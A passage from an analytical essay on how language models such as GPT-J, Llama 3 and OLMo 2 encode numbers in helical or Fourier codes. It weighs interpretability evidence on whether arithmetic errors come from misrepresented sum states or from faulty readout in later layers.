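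The same pattern appeared on longer sums. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o rarely failed on such short sums, so Levy and Geva gave it more numbers to add (the paper gives the count as 20 in one place and 15 in another). Most of its wrong answers were also off by a multiple of 10.

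Levy and Geva argue that if a model worked with the plain value of a number, noise would shift its position on a number line, and wrong answers would cluster around the right one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model would answer 831 or 834 more often than 633 or 823. Levy and Geva found the reverse, and conclude that models represent each decimal digit separately. The helix code would lead to much the same errors, so this pattern doesn't show which of the two representations models use.

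Zhou and colleagues also produced large and small errors on purpose. They first trained GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on addition until it got 99.7 per cent of new sums right. They then filtered either the slow waves or the fast waves out of what its layers contributed to the logits. Removing the slow waves from the MLPs cut accuracy to 36 per cent, and every wrong answer was off by a multiple of ten. Removing the fast waves from the attention heads cut accuracy to 78 per cent, and every wrong answer was within 5 of the right one.

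A GPT-2-XL model trained on addition without first learning from ordinary text developed no Fourier features. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were never more than 2 away from the correct one. Off-by-one errors are therefore typical of a model that represents size roughly and has nothing like the small circles, while off-by-ten errors are typical of a model whose small circles work but which represents size poorly.

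### Ten is a short step on the helix

The geometry of the helix code shows why. Two points on a circle of radius 1, separated by an angle θ, have a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos θ. If all four circles have radius 1 and the linear term is left aside, the squared distance between the states for two numbers that differ by d is the sum over the circles:

D²(d) = Σ [2 − 2 cos(2πd/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

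Starting from 83, this gives:

| From 83 to | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 4.00 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 5.77 |
| 85 | 0 | 3.62 | 1.38 | 0.02 | 5.02 |
| 88 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 8.10 |
| 93 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 103 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 133 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The numbers 83 and 93 share a point on each of the three small circles, so the squared distance from 83 to 93 is about one-fifteenth of that from 83 to 84. Every other number that ends in 3, even 133, is also closer to 83 than 84 is.

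Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles in GPT-J's actual states tend to get larger as the period gets longer, which moves 93 further from 83. If the other three circles were equal, the largest would need about 3.9 times their radius for 93 to be as far from 83 as 84 is. The linear term also separates the tens. When they measured the distances between GPT-J's operand states directly, they found a striking period of ten, but the distances also kept growing as the numbers got further apart. The table's ranking is therefore a guide to which confusions are easy, and it probably makes distant numbers such as 133 look too close.

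Off-by-ten errors should be common whichever part of the model is at fault. Suppose the correct sum is 83 and the middle layers build the sum state with some random error. A displacement of 0.31 towards the state for 93 takes it to the midpoint between 83 and 93, while reaching the midpoint between 83 and 84 takes a displacement of 1.20. As the random error grows, the sum state will start to land nearer to 93 or 73 long before it lands nearer to 84.

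Suppose the sum state is exactly right and the later layers score each possible answer by adding the cosines of the four angles between its point and that state. The correct answer, 83, scores 4, while 73 and 93 score 3.81 and 84 scores 1.12. A slight bias in the scoring could push 73 past 83, but only a large one could do the same for 84. GPT-J's wrong answers are mostly ten too low or ten too high, which is what one would expect from either an inexact sum state or biased scoring. A code that never marked the tens precisely would also produce these errors.

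### One missed carry in different tokens

How a slip appears in the data also depends on how the model divides its answer into tokens:

| How the model writes the answer | Correct tokens | Tokens with a missed carry | Error in the token | Error in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, as GPT-J does for 46 + 37 | 83 | 73 | −10 | −10 |
| One token per digit, as Mistral-7B does | 8, 3 | 7, 3 | −1 | −10 |
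| Three digits per token, as Llama-3-8B does for 111,382 + 111,634 | 223, 016 | 222, 016 | −1 | −1,000 |

An "off-by-one" error in a study of digit tokens can be the same mistake as an "off-by-ten" error in a study of whole-number tokens, and a different mistake from answering 82 for 83. For instance, *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces Qwen3-4B's off-by-one digits to a carry that is one too low or too high.

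Models that write an answer in several tokens have a difficulty that GPT-J does not have with two-digit sums. They write from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. To answer 147 + 255, a model with digit tokens has to output the 4 of 402 before it writes the tens or the ones. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that such models take only the next column into account. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, the next column gives 4 + 9 = 13, so there is a carry. For 147 + 255 it gives 4 + 5 = 9, which carries only if the ones do. A model that ignores the ones has to guess, and if it guesses wrong its answer starts with 3.

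Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both use one token per digit, with 100 sums for each type of carry. Both models usually got the first digit right when the next column alone determined whether there was a carry. They often got it wrong when that column summed to 9, whether or not a carry came through. Consistent with this, a probe at the point where the models produce the first digit recovered the last digit of the answer less than 24 per cent of the time. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at once, made the same kind of mistake on six-digit sums such as the one in the table, where the carry starts in the tens and passes through a column that sums to 9 into the thousands.

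Their estimate of the overall error rate is weaker evidence for the proposal than the results on the hand-picked sums. They calculate that looking one column ahead would give the right first digit 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the 97.1 per cent that Gemma-7B achieved and the 94.6 per cent that Mistral-7B achieved. The calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but with random digits the sum is 9 one time in ten. Allowing for this lowers the prediction to 95 per cent, below Gemma-7B's accuracy.

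### Sums of up to a hundred digits

The fullest count of errors in larger models is in *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026). They gave each model 10,000 sums of random numbers, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." A reply containing several numbers counted as correct if any of them was. Even with this lenient grading, every model that worked without tools scored well below 100 per cent, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Accuracy did not fall steadily with length, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

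Bie and colleagues then tested each wrong answer against two definitions. An answer contains a misalignment error if its first six digits match those of the sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. For 555,555 + 123,456, an answer that starts with 567900 counts, because shifting the first operand by one place gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 per cent of the time.

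A close carry error involves a column whose sum, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10, just below or at the threshold for carrying. Bie and colleagues compare the answer with the correct one from the left and stop at the first wrong digit. If that digit is one too high and the column to its right sums to 9, the model has carried when it shouldn't have. If the digit is one too low and the column to its right sums to 10, the model has failed to carry. For 11 + 19 = 30, any answer in the twenties qualifies. This test is looser than the one for misalignment because it ignores everything after the first wrong digit. Even so, few errors would pass it by chance. About a fifth of columns sum to 9 or 10, so if the first wrong digit were equally likely to be any of the nine other digits, about 2 per cent of errors would qualify.

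| Model | Developer | Errors that fit either definition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither definition. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long.

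Misalignment seems closely related to how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with a shorter group at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. It was clearly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the operands, they most often shifted them by three places, and both appear to group digits in threes as well. The Gemini models and Gemma 3, which appear to use one token per digit, most often shifted them by one place. In both cases, the most common shift was one token. Longer tokens may still help, since the models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall.

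Close carry errors look more like random failures. Bie and colleagues model them with a single probability p of failing at any one close carry. If the failures are independent, a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2 per cent, a 75-digit sum, which typically has 15 close carries, would be correct about 74 per cent of the time. To test this formula, they took sums with exactly 15 close carries, set p to match each model's overall error rate, and compared the observed positions of the first error with the predicted ones. The match was very good for Gemma 3 27B and fairly good for most of the others. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry, which fits a general tendency to do better on the final digits.

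### Tools and written-out reasoning

Giving a model a calculator removes most of these errors. Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short Python programs, and its accuracy stayed far above that of the other models. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly. The copying errors reveal little about how the model adds, because the program had already computed the correct answer.

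Reasoning at length before answering also helps, but less reliably. The newest figures come from *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of numerical task and number format. The tasks include comparing, converting and multiplying numbers as well as adding them, so the results are not error rates for addition. On numbers longer than the benchmark's familiar range, GPT-5.4 got 40 per cent exactly right and Claude Opus 4.6 50 per cent.

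Ni ran Gemini 3 once with minimal reasoning and once with a high reasoning budget. On the longer numbers, the high budget raised its score from 63.4 to 85.0 per cent. On numbers of familiar length, its score fell from 92.5 to 86.4 per cent, and it used about 21 times as many tokens per question. The gain on longer numbers was about three times as large for tasks that require following a procedure, such as arithmetic, as for tasks that mainly require reading a number correctly. Ni suggests that written steps help the model keep track of carries and columns, but add chances for error on easy questions. These results cover only the three model families Ni tested, and later models may do better.

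### Errors that the helix code does not explain

These errors may not all be faults in a helix code. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the code in models with six to eight billion parameters, on sums with single-token answers, and note that models of other sizes may learn to add differently.

Misalignment has no equivalent in the sums they studied, because each operand is one token and there are no columns to line up. Close carry errors do have an equivalent, the missed carry that turns 83 into 73, but the geometry of the code doesn't predict the form they take in digit tokens. On the equal-sized circles, 8 is no closer to 7 than it is to 6 or 4. If a model were confusing digits that are close together in the code, it would be off by two or four at least as often as by one. Bie and colleagues found instead that digits off by one, next to a column summing to 9 or 10, were much more common than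 any other combination, which points to errors in deciding whether to carry.

*Close enough?* (2026) reports that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B multiplied numbers, wrong digits in one column of the product were 12.7 times more likely to be an even distance from the right digit than an odd one. The model apparently tended to get the digit's parity right when it got the digit itself wrong, which a circle of period 2 would make possible. This is one column in one small model, though, and the result may not carry over to addition.

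The errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of two numbers, and those of GPT-4o on sums of many numbers, look like those of a model with a helix code. Zhou and colleagues only hypothesized that the closed models they tested use such a code, since they could observe the answers but not the internal states. Researchers can therefore learn most about the helix code from the errors of small open models on sums with single-token answers, where they can compare the wrong answer with the state that led to it.

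## The view that the helix code misrepresents the number

One explanation of a wrong sum is that the helix code itself misrepresents the number. On this view, if GPT-J completes "46+37=" with 73, the sum state lies at the position for 73 on the helix, and the later layers only read it out.

### Why a state at the place for 73 would be false

Defenders of this view need a reason to say that the state represents 73 when the sum is 83. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activation in a language model represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments on GPT-J already give good reason to think that the helix code meets the first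 two criteria.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) shows how the misrepresentation criterion could be met, using a network that implements an algorithm imperfectly. Given two shapes and two faces, the algorithm checks whether the shapes match and whether the faces show the same expression, then compares the two results. Suppose a network nearly always works this way, but one pair of different shapes puts it into the state it normally enters when the shapes match, and it gives the wrong answer. The natural description is that the network misrepresents the shapes as the same, and that this helps explain the answer.

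Addition fits the same description. Normally, the state at the helix position for 73 occurs after "50+23=" or "41+32=", and the later layers turn it into the answer 73. If it occurs after "46+37=", it misrepresents the sum, 83, as 73, which explains why the model prints 73.

A critic can reply that a different algorithm fits the network without exceptions. It matches the Clock algorithm, except that it requires the state at the place for 73 when the operands are 46 and 37. On that reading, none of the network's states is false. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, raises the same difficulty about content. A network's "horse" state might also switch on for a cow at night. If researchers look only at when it switches on, they can't tell whether it means "horse" and is sometimes false, or means "horse, or cow at night" and is always true. Similarly, the state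 at the place for 73 might mean "73, or 83 if the operands are 46 and 37".

The exceptions in this reading are simply a list of the model's mistakes. Nobody can write that list before seeing the mistakes, so the reading can't be used to predict whether the model will get 47 + 37 right or to explain why it got 46 + 37 wrong. A perfect fit is also too easy to achieve. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, under a few mild conditions and with no limit on how complicated the mapping may be, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Anyone who wants to say what a network computes must therefore prefer some mappings to others, and the obvious choice is simple ones that extend to new cases. That preference favours the ordinary Clock algorithm. The speakers in the dialogue suggest another answer, that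 a state's content depends on what training optimised it for as well as on when it occurs.

The argument is therefore only as good as the rule that pairs states with numbers. If the rule covers only the numbers researchers used to find it, "the place for 73" doesn't mean much.

### Reading numbers from embeddings

The best evidence for a general rule comes from Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They studied embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter a model, in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which all have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Earlier probes had recovered numbers from models' internal states with low accuracy, which suggested that models store numbers only roughly. Kadlčík and colleagues suspected that the accuracy was low because the probes did not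 account for the waves in the code.

Numbers pose an unusual problem for a probe. A model has only one embedding for 42, so researchers can't train a probe on some examples of 42 and test it on others. They have to test it on numbers that its training left out. The probe that Kadlčík and colleagues designed gives every number n from 0 to 999 a score:

score(n) = (W_out · sₙ) · (W_in · x)

Here x is the embedding and W_in is a learned matrix that compresses it to 100 values. The vector sₙ contains sines and cosines of n at many frequencies, which the researchers chose in advance, and W_out is a learned matrix that converts sₙ to 100 values. The score measures how well the two sets of values match, and the probe's answer is the number with the highest score. Because W_in and W_out are the same for every number, the probe can get 42 right without being trained on it only if the embedding of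 42 follows the same pattern as the others.

Kadlčík and colleagues repeated the test 20 times, leaving out a different twentieth of the numbers each time. The probe had to choose among all thousand numbers, yet its accuracy was near-perfect for almost every model, from one billion to about 70 billion parameters. It consistently did better than probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic scale or a binary code. When the researchers gave the probe random vectors, or shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, its accuracy fell to zero.

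A probe that decodes unseen numbers is stronger evidence than the presence of waves alone, because embeddings can contain waves even when the digits can't be recovered from them. In one experiment in *Convergent Evolution*, an LSTM, an older kind of network, learned from the same text as a transformer. Its number embeddings had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear classifier recovered the last digit from them no better than chance. Numbers with the same last digit had such different embeddings that the ten groups overlapped.

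The probe doesn't test the helix formula, because it uses many more frequencies than the helix's four circles and has no linear term. An embedding is also not yet an operand state. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix fit had a much larger causal effect when applied to the output of GPT-J's first layer than when applied to the embedding that enters it. The first layer therefore helps build the operand state, and it might correct a faulty embedding or make it worse.

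### Sums with an operand that the probe gets wrong

If embeddings follow a general rule, the few that break it may cause errors. Kadlčík and colleagues tested eight models on adding numbers from 1 to 499 and on subtracting numbers below 1,000 with positive answers. For each wrong answer from six of the models, they checked whether the probe had failed to decode either operand.

| Model | Additions wrong | Share of these with an undecodable operand | Subtractions wrong | Share of these with an undecodable operand |
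|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | – | 0.37% | – |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | – | 0.00% | – |

The shares vary widely, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how often a sum would include an undecodable operand by chance. If the probe fails on a fraction p of the numbers, a sum of two random numbers includes at least one such number with probability 1 − (1 − p)². For OLMo 2 13B, chance alone would produce a share of 41 per cent only if the probe failed on about 23 per cent of the numbers, which doesn't sound like near-perfect decoding. Chance may still explain part of the share, since Kadlčík and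 colleagues note that the shares tend to be higher for models whose embeddings the probe captured less well.

Kadlčík and colleagues list the numbers that the probe got wrong for Llama 3 1B: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 falls within the range of the additions. About 0.4 per cent of the possible sums include the number 4, but those sums account for 4.61 per cent of the errors. The model must therefore have got roughly 30 per cent of its sums with a 4 wrong, against about 2.5 per cent of the others. This links the misplaced embedding to wrong answers much more closely than the raw share of 4.61 per cent does.

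Subtraction gives the opposite result. Three of the four numbers (4, 977 and 999) can be operands in subtraction. They occur in 0.60 per cent of the possible problems but only 0.39 per cent of the errors, so the model did slightly better with them than with other numbers. Evidently a misplaced embedding doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. The 4 might be difficult in addition for some reason unrelated to its place in the code.

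*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper arguing that such models have representations, helps explain this. A driver who crosses Toronto on the highways will do just as well with a map that is accurate only about the highways as with a fully accurate one. The same representation can also lead to success in one algorithm and failure in another, so neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure on its own. A defender of the vehicle view can accept all of this, because an inaccurate map still explains why a driver got lost on a side street, even if it would not have misled anyone on the highway. But the explanation has to include how later layers use the embedding, and for Llama 3 1B nobody has yet shown why the 4 should matter in addition but not in subtraction.

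Kadlčík and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B tended to assign lower probability to their answers when those answers were wrong. In Llama 3 1B, the same few attention heads in layers 13 to 15 raised or lowered the logits in both right and wrong answers, though the pattern was noisier in the wrong ones. The researchers conclude that successes and failures differ in degree rather than kind.

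If the sum state were exactly at the place for 73, the model should answer 73 confidently, as it does after "50+23=". Low confidence fits better with a state somewhere between 73 and 83, or with an uncertain reading of the state. On the vehicle view, many wrong states are therefore probably inaccurate without matching the state for any other number.

### Repairing four embeddings

A correlation between misplaced embeddings and errors could have some third cause. To test whether the embeddings were responsible, Kadlčík and colleagues froze the parameters of the probe for Llama 3 1B and adjusted the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 step by step until they better fit the probe. They then tested the model on problems in which one of the four numbers was an operand or the correct answer. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent in addition and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent in multiplication.

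*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarises Harding's reasoning behind the test. If making a model's states less informative about a feature damages its performance, the model was using that information. If changing a state so that the probe's prediction moves towards the true value improves performance, the original state was misrepresenting the feature. The repair is the second kind of intervention, and it comes closer to showing that a bad vehicle caused wrong answers than any of the shares in the table do.

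However, the repair leaves about three quarters of the errors in place. The remaining error rate on these sums was about five times the model's rate on ordinary additions, though the two tests cover different ranges of numbers. Some errors may remain because the later layers learned to work with the old embeddings, and moving four vectors after training could disrupt that. If so, the original misplacement may have caused more errors than the repair removed.

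The reported figures also don't separate better representation of the operands from better readout of the answer. If the test set included every sum with an answer up to 999, then in about a third of the problems one of the four numbers appeared only as the answer. For example, 977 isn't an operand in 500 + 477, so repairing its embedding could help only at the output. Many small models use the same table of vectors to embed tokens and to compute their logits. In such a model, changing the vector for 977 also changes how strongly the last layer favours 977 as an answer, which could improve accuracy without improving the representation of any operand.

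Kadlčík and colleagues call the experiment anecdotal in scale, because the probe left only four embeddings to repair. A useful control would nudge well-placed embeddings in the same way and check whether the model also improves.

*Convergent Evolution* offers some independent support. One small transformer learned from ordinary text, and another learned from the same text with every number replaced at random by another. Both models' embeddings had waves, but only those from the intact text sorted numbers cleanly by last digit. The researchers then trained both models on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the model with the cleaner embeddings learned much faster. Cleaner embeddings seem to make addition easier to learn, although the other model also missed everything else that intact text teaches about numbers.

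### What a misplaced embedding of 977 represents

Suppose a model receives "977+12=" and its embedding for 977 lies off the pattern that the other numbers follow. The target is 977, because the rest of the model uses the embedding as the first number in the sum, but the embedding's content is less clear.

The embedding of 977 could be a false representation. For example, it might sit at the position that the rule for the other numbers assigns to 967, and it would then represent 967. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a code made only of circles, adding the operands' angles always gives exactly the code for the sum. This makes the possibility testable, because an operand that is off by some angle puts the sum off by the same angle, whatever the other operand is. A model that represented 977 as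 967 would answer 979 to "977+12=" and 987 to "977+20=", and nearly all of its sums with 977 would be ten too low.

Llama 3 1B doesn't seem to behave like this. Before the repair, it correctly answered 82.4 per cent of the additions involving the four numbers. If its later layers had consistently processed the embeddings as those of other numbers, it would have got most of these additions wrong. The figure pools all four numbers and reflects accuracy on 0 and 4 more than on 977, because 977 can rarely be an operand in sums with answers below 1,000.

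Another possibility is that the embedding doesn't represent any number. The probe has to choose one of a thousand numbers, so it will produce an answer even for a vector that follows no pattern. Its failure on 977 therefore doesn't show that the embedding represents a different number, and may not even show that the embedding is faulty. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built an improved probe and tested it on days of the week and months of the year. All of its errors were on the first item in the list, even after they reversed the order, so they suspect that the probe has a blind spot at zero. If the earlier probe has the same blind spot, the embedding of 0 may be sound.

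If the later layers couldn't use the embedding, though, the model couldn't get most of its sums right. At the very least, the vector works as a label that distinguishes this token from the others, and the later layers may have learned separately what to do with it. In that case it represents 977 the way an entry in a list does, and it resembles the shuffled waggle dances, which carry content without an orderly structure.

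The mistakes that a misplaced embedding causes might also be forced errors, in Cummins's sense that the scheme contains no representation of the target. A model has only one embedding for the token 977, so the error is forced at that point. It isn't forced for the model as a whole, because the first layer could in principle move the operand state to the right place, and the model may have no difficulty building an accurate state for 977 as the sum of 500 and 477.

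The evidence best fits the view that the embedding of 4 in Llama 3 1B represents the right number inaccurately. The embedding is close enough to its proper place for the model to answer about 70 per cent of the additions with a 4 correctly, but far enough away to make mistakes much more common. The repair helped by reducing this inaccuracy.

### Sound operands and a wrong sum

Most errors don't involve a misplaced operand. The probe decoded both operands correctly in 92 per cent of the wrong additions in Llama 3 8B, and even in OLMo 2 13B it did so in 59 per cent. A defender of the vehicle view has to hold that in these errors the code is sound and the middle layers built the wrong member of it.

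A misplaced operand and a faulty combining step are different faults, although both end with a false sum state. When an operand is misplaced, the middle layers may combine the two states correctly, but the sum state inherits the operand's error. When both operands are represented correctly and the sum state is still wrong, the misrepresentation comes from a miscomputation in the combining step, which repairing the embeddings can't prevent. A misplaced operand should also produce similar errors with many different partners, while a fault in the combining step may affect 46 + 37 but not 46 + 38.

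Štefánik and colleagues looked for false states in the layers after the embeddings. Their probe has fewer redundant parts than the earlier one because it fits one sine wave to each of its internal values and learns the wave's frequency, height and starting point. They trained it on numbers in ordinary sentences from recipes, medical codes and other texts. It recovered more than 90 per cent of the numbers at most layers of six models with between one billion and 15 billion parameters. A probe trained on most of a model's layers also worked almost perfectly on a middle layer left out of its training. A single rule thus seems to hold across most of a model's layers, which strengthens the claim that a state has a determinate place in the code.

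They also trained probes to recover a calculation's correct result from the model's states. In Llama 3.2 3B, these probes succeeded much more often when the model went on to answer correctly, as one would expect if wrong answers came from wrong states.

In their boldest test, Štefánik and colleagues pushed the model's states towards the expected pattern. For each possible answer, they built a vector that the probes decode as that number. When the model was about to give a wrong answer, they blended the vector for the right answer into its state at one layer. With the best layer and blend, this corrected up to 30 per cent of the errors in multiplication and up to 42 per cent of those in division. They take this as direct evidence that the accuracy of the waves affects the accuracy of the answers.

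The experiment shows less than that, because the artificial vector supplies the right answer as well as a cleaner wave. It shows that later layers can act on a state that follows the pattern, as the vehicle view requires, but not that the original states were wrong because their waves were irregular. The researchers also didn't steer additions, because they found almost no errors there to correct. In the same case study the model got every addition right, yet for 1.4 per cent of those sums the probes couldn't find the correct result at any layer. Either the probes missed it or the model doesn't always need the waves.

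Some of their other figures count against the vehicle view. A probe at some layer recovered the correct result for 56.8 per cent of the wrong subtractions, 26.3 per cent of the wrong multiplications and 94.4 per cent of the wrong divisions. So the model seems, at least some of the time, to have built the right state and then lost it. Some layers appear to damage correct results from earlier layers, and removing one such layer cut multiplication errors by 26 per cent. A defender of the vehicle view can reply that the damaged state is the one that reaches the output, and that this state is false. That reply works only if the damage occurs in the state itself rather than in the way the last layers turn it into logits.

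### A model that adds without the waves

OLMo 2 32B is the hardest case for the view to explain. It got only 0.05 per cent of the additions wrong, fewer than any other model in the comparison except Phi 4. Yet its number embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them. Kadlčík and colleagues say this calls into question how far findings about Fourier features, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, apply to other models. If a model can add almost perfectly without the code, departures from the code in other models may not cause their errors.

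One reply is that the vehicle view doesn't require all models to share a code, because different models can use different vehicles for the same job. In *Convergent Evolution*, small transformers learned addition from scratch, with every operand and sum below 1,000 as a single token. Nothing in that task forces a model to use circles. One of the transformers learned to answer sums it had not seen, even though its embeddings contained no usable information about last digits. OLMo 2 32B could similarly have a code that Kadlčík and colleagues' probe was not designed to find.

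It is also possible that OLMo 2 32B builds the waves in later layers. The probe did poorly on the model's embeddings, and in GPT-J the first layer already does much to shape the number states. Probing OLMo's middle layers might have settled the matter, but Štefánik and colleagues excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters because of limited hardware.

Irregular embeddings may still reduce accuracy. OLMo 2 32B got 0.37 per cent of the subtractions wrong, about twice as many as OLMo 2 13B and slightly more than OLMo 2 7B, although larger models in the comparison generally did better. The difference is small and comes from one prompt format, so it is at most weak evidence of such an effect.

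Neither reply gives a rule for deciding which number a state in OLMo 2 32B represents. Without one, there is no basis for calling any of the model's states false, and its few errors can't count as misrepresentations by a helix code. The rule is much better established for GPT-J and the Llama models, but the vehicle view still lacks a measurement of where the sum state lies when those models add incorrectly.

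## The view that the sum is represented correctly and the reading fails

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not measure the sum state on failed sums either, but they drew the opposite conclusion about GPT-J. In an appendix on the model's errors, they argue that the errors arise when its later layers turn the sum state into an answer. On this view, if GPT-J completes "46+37=" with 73, it has represented 83 correctly and its later layers have decoded it wrongly.

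### GPT-J's wrong answers

In more than half of the 1,950 sums that GPT-J got wrong, it answered with a number. Of these wrong numbers, 45.7 per cent were ten too low and 27.9 per cent were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether GPT-J fails to carry when it builds the sum state, or whether the later layers read that state badly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries explain the answers that are ten too low. A model can miss a carry only where one is due, so the units digits of the operands in these problems should add up to ten or more, as 6 and 7 do in 46 + 37. They compared these answers with the other errors using a chi-squared test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would produce. Units digits that require a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were ten too low, at the usual threshold of 0.05. They concluded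 that the missed-carry explanation was false and turned to the later layers.

They ranked GPT-J's neurons by direct effect on the logits and kept the top 693, which together produce 80 per cent of that effect. To see which answers each neuron favours, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to a single component's output. These neurons typically raise and lower the logits of the numbers from 0 to 198 in waves. A neuron whose input varies mainly with one of the helix's periods often has an output with the same period.

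The individual patterns were too complicated to describe with simple waves, so Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the model's final logits instead. For each problem, they fitted a straight line to the logits of all the possible answers, subtracted the line, and broke the remainder into waves. The most common main period was 10. This means 73 and 93 also receive high logits when the sum is 83, so errors of ten are to be expected. The fitted line nearly always sloped downwards, which gives smaller answers an advantage. Kantamneni and Tegmark use this slope to explain why answers are more often ten too low than ten too high, and why GPT-J fails more on large operands.

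### Further reasons to blame the later layers

Some of their other results also support this view. In GPT-J's operand states, the circle of period 100, the only one that separates 73 from 83, tends to be the largest, whereas the logits vary mainly with a period of 10. If the sum state resembles the operand states in this respect, information about the tens is strong going into the later layers and weak coming out, as one would expect from a lossy reading.

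GPT-J's non-numeric answers also suggest that a misplaced sum state is not the cause of these errors. They make up somewhat less than half of its errors, although the model was prompted to output only a number. Every whole number has its own place in the code, so a misplaced sum state should produce a wrong number. When the model outputs something else, it may never have built a sum state, or other information in the stream may have outweighed it.

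Some evidence also suggests that parts of GPT-J lower the logit of the right answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark held certain neurons at their average activity, that logit rose on average, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the intervention helped some prompts a great deal and others not at all, but they did not investigate further. The finding would support the reading view more strongly if they had shown that those neurons are in the later layers.

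### What the carry test rules out

A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, but this test was large enough to be informative. GPT-J gave at least 975 wrong numbers, at least 445 of which were ten too low. Two random digits add up to ten or more 45 per cent of the time. If every answer that was ten too low came from a missed carry, the units digits would add up to ten or more in all of those problems, and the test would almost certainly have detected the difference. With groups of this size, it would usually detect a gap of about nine percentage points, the gap expected if one in six of these answers came from a missed carry.

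So missed carries probably do not explain most of the errors, though they may explain a minority. The result also does not show that GPT-J handles carries well. If sums with a carry were harder in general, carries would be overrepresented in both of the groups that Kantamneni and Tegmark compared, so comparing the groups would not reveal the difficulty.

The greater problem is that a missed carry is only one way to build a bad sum state, and an unlikely one, because the Clock algorithm has no separate carry step. For example, 42 + 31 needs no carry. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 151.2 and 111.6 degrees, which add up to 262.8, the angle for 73. If the middle layers rotated the state 36 degrees too little on this circle but got the small circles right, the state would land at 63. The answer would be ten too low, for a reason unrelated to the units digits.

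The argument by elimination therefore fails because missed carries and bad reading are not the only possible causes of GPT-J's errors. An imprecise rotation in the middle layers could also cause them.

### What the slope explains

The period of 10 in the logits does not favour either view. If the sum state for 46 + 37 lay at the position for 73 instead of 83, the logits would peak at 73, with 63 and 83 close behind, and would still have a period of 10. The pattern also comes from data pooled across all the problems, four fifths of which GPT-J got right. The period of 10 explains why a wrong answer is likely to be off by ten, but not why the model gets 46 + 37 wrong and 50 + 33 right.

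The downward slope looks like better evidence, because it is a plausible fault in the reading. But a slope alone cannot produce GPT-J's errors. Suppose the sum state is exactly right, and the later layers score each number m that ends in the correct digit by its closeness on the largest circle, minus a penalty for size:

score(m) = A · cos(2π(m − 83)/100) − s · m

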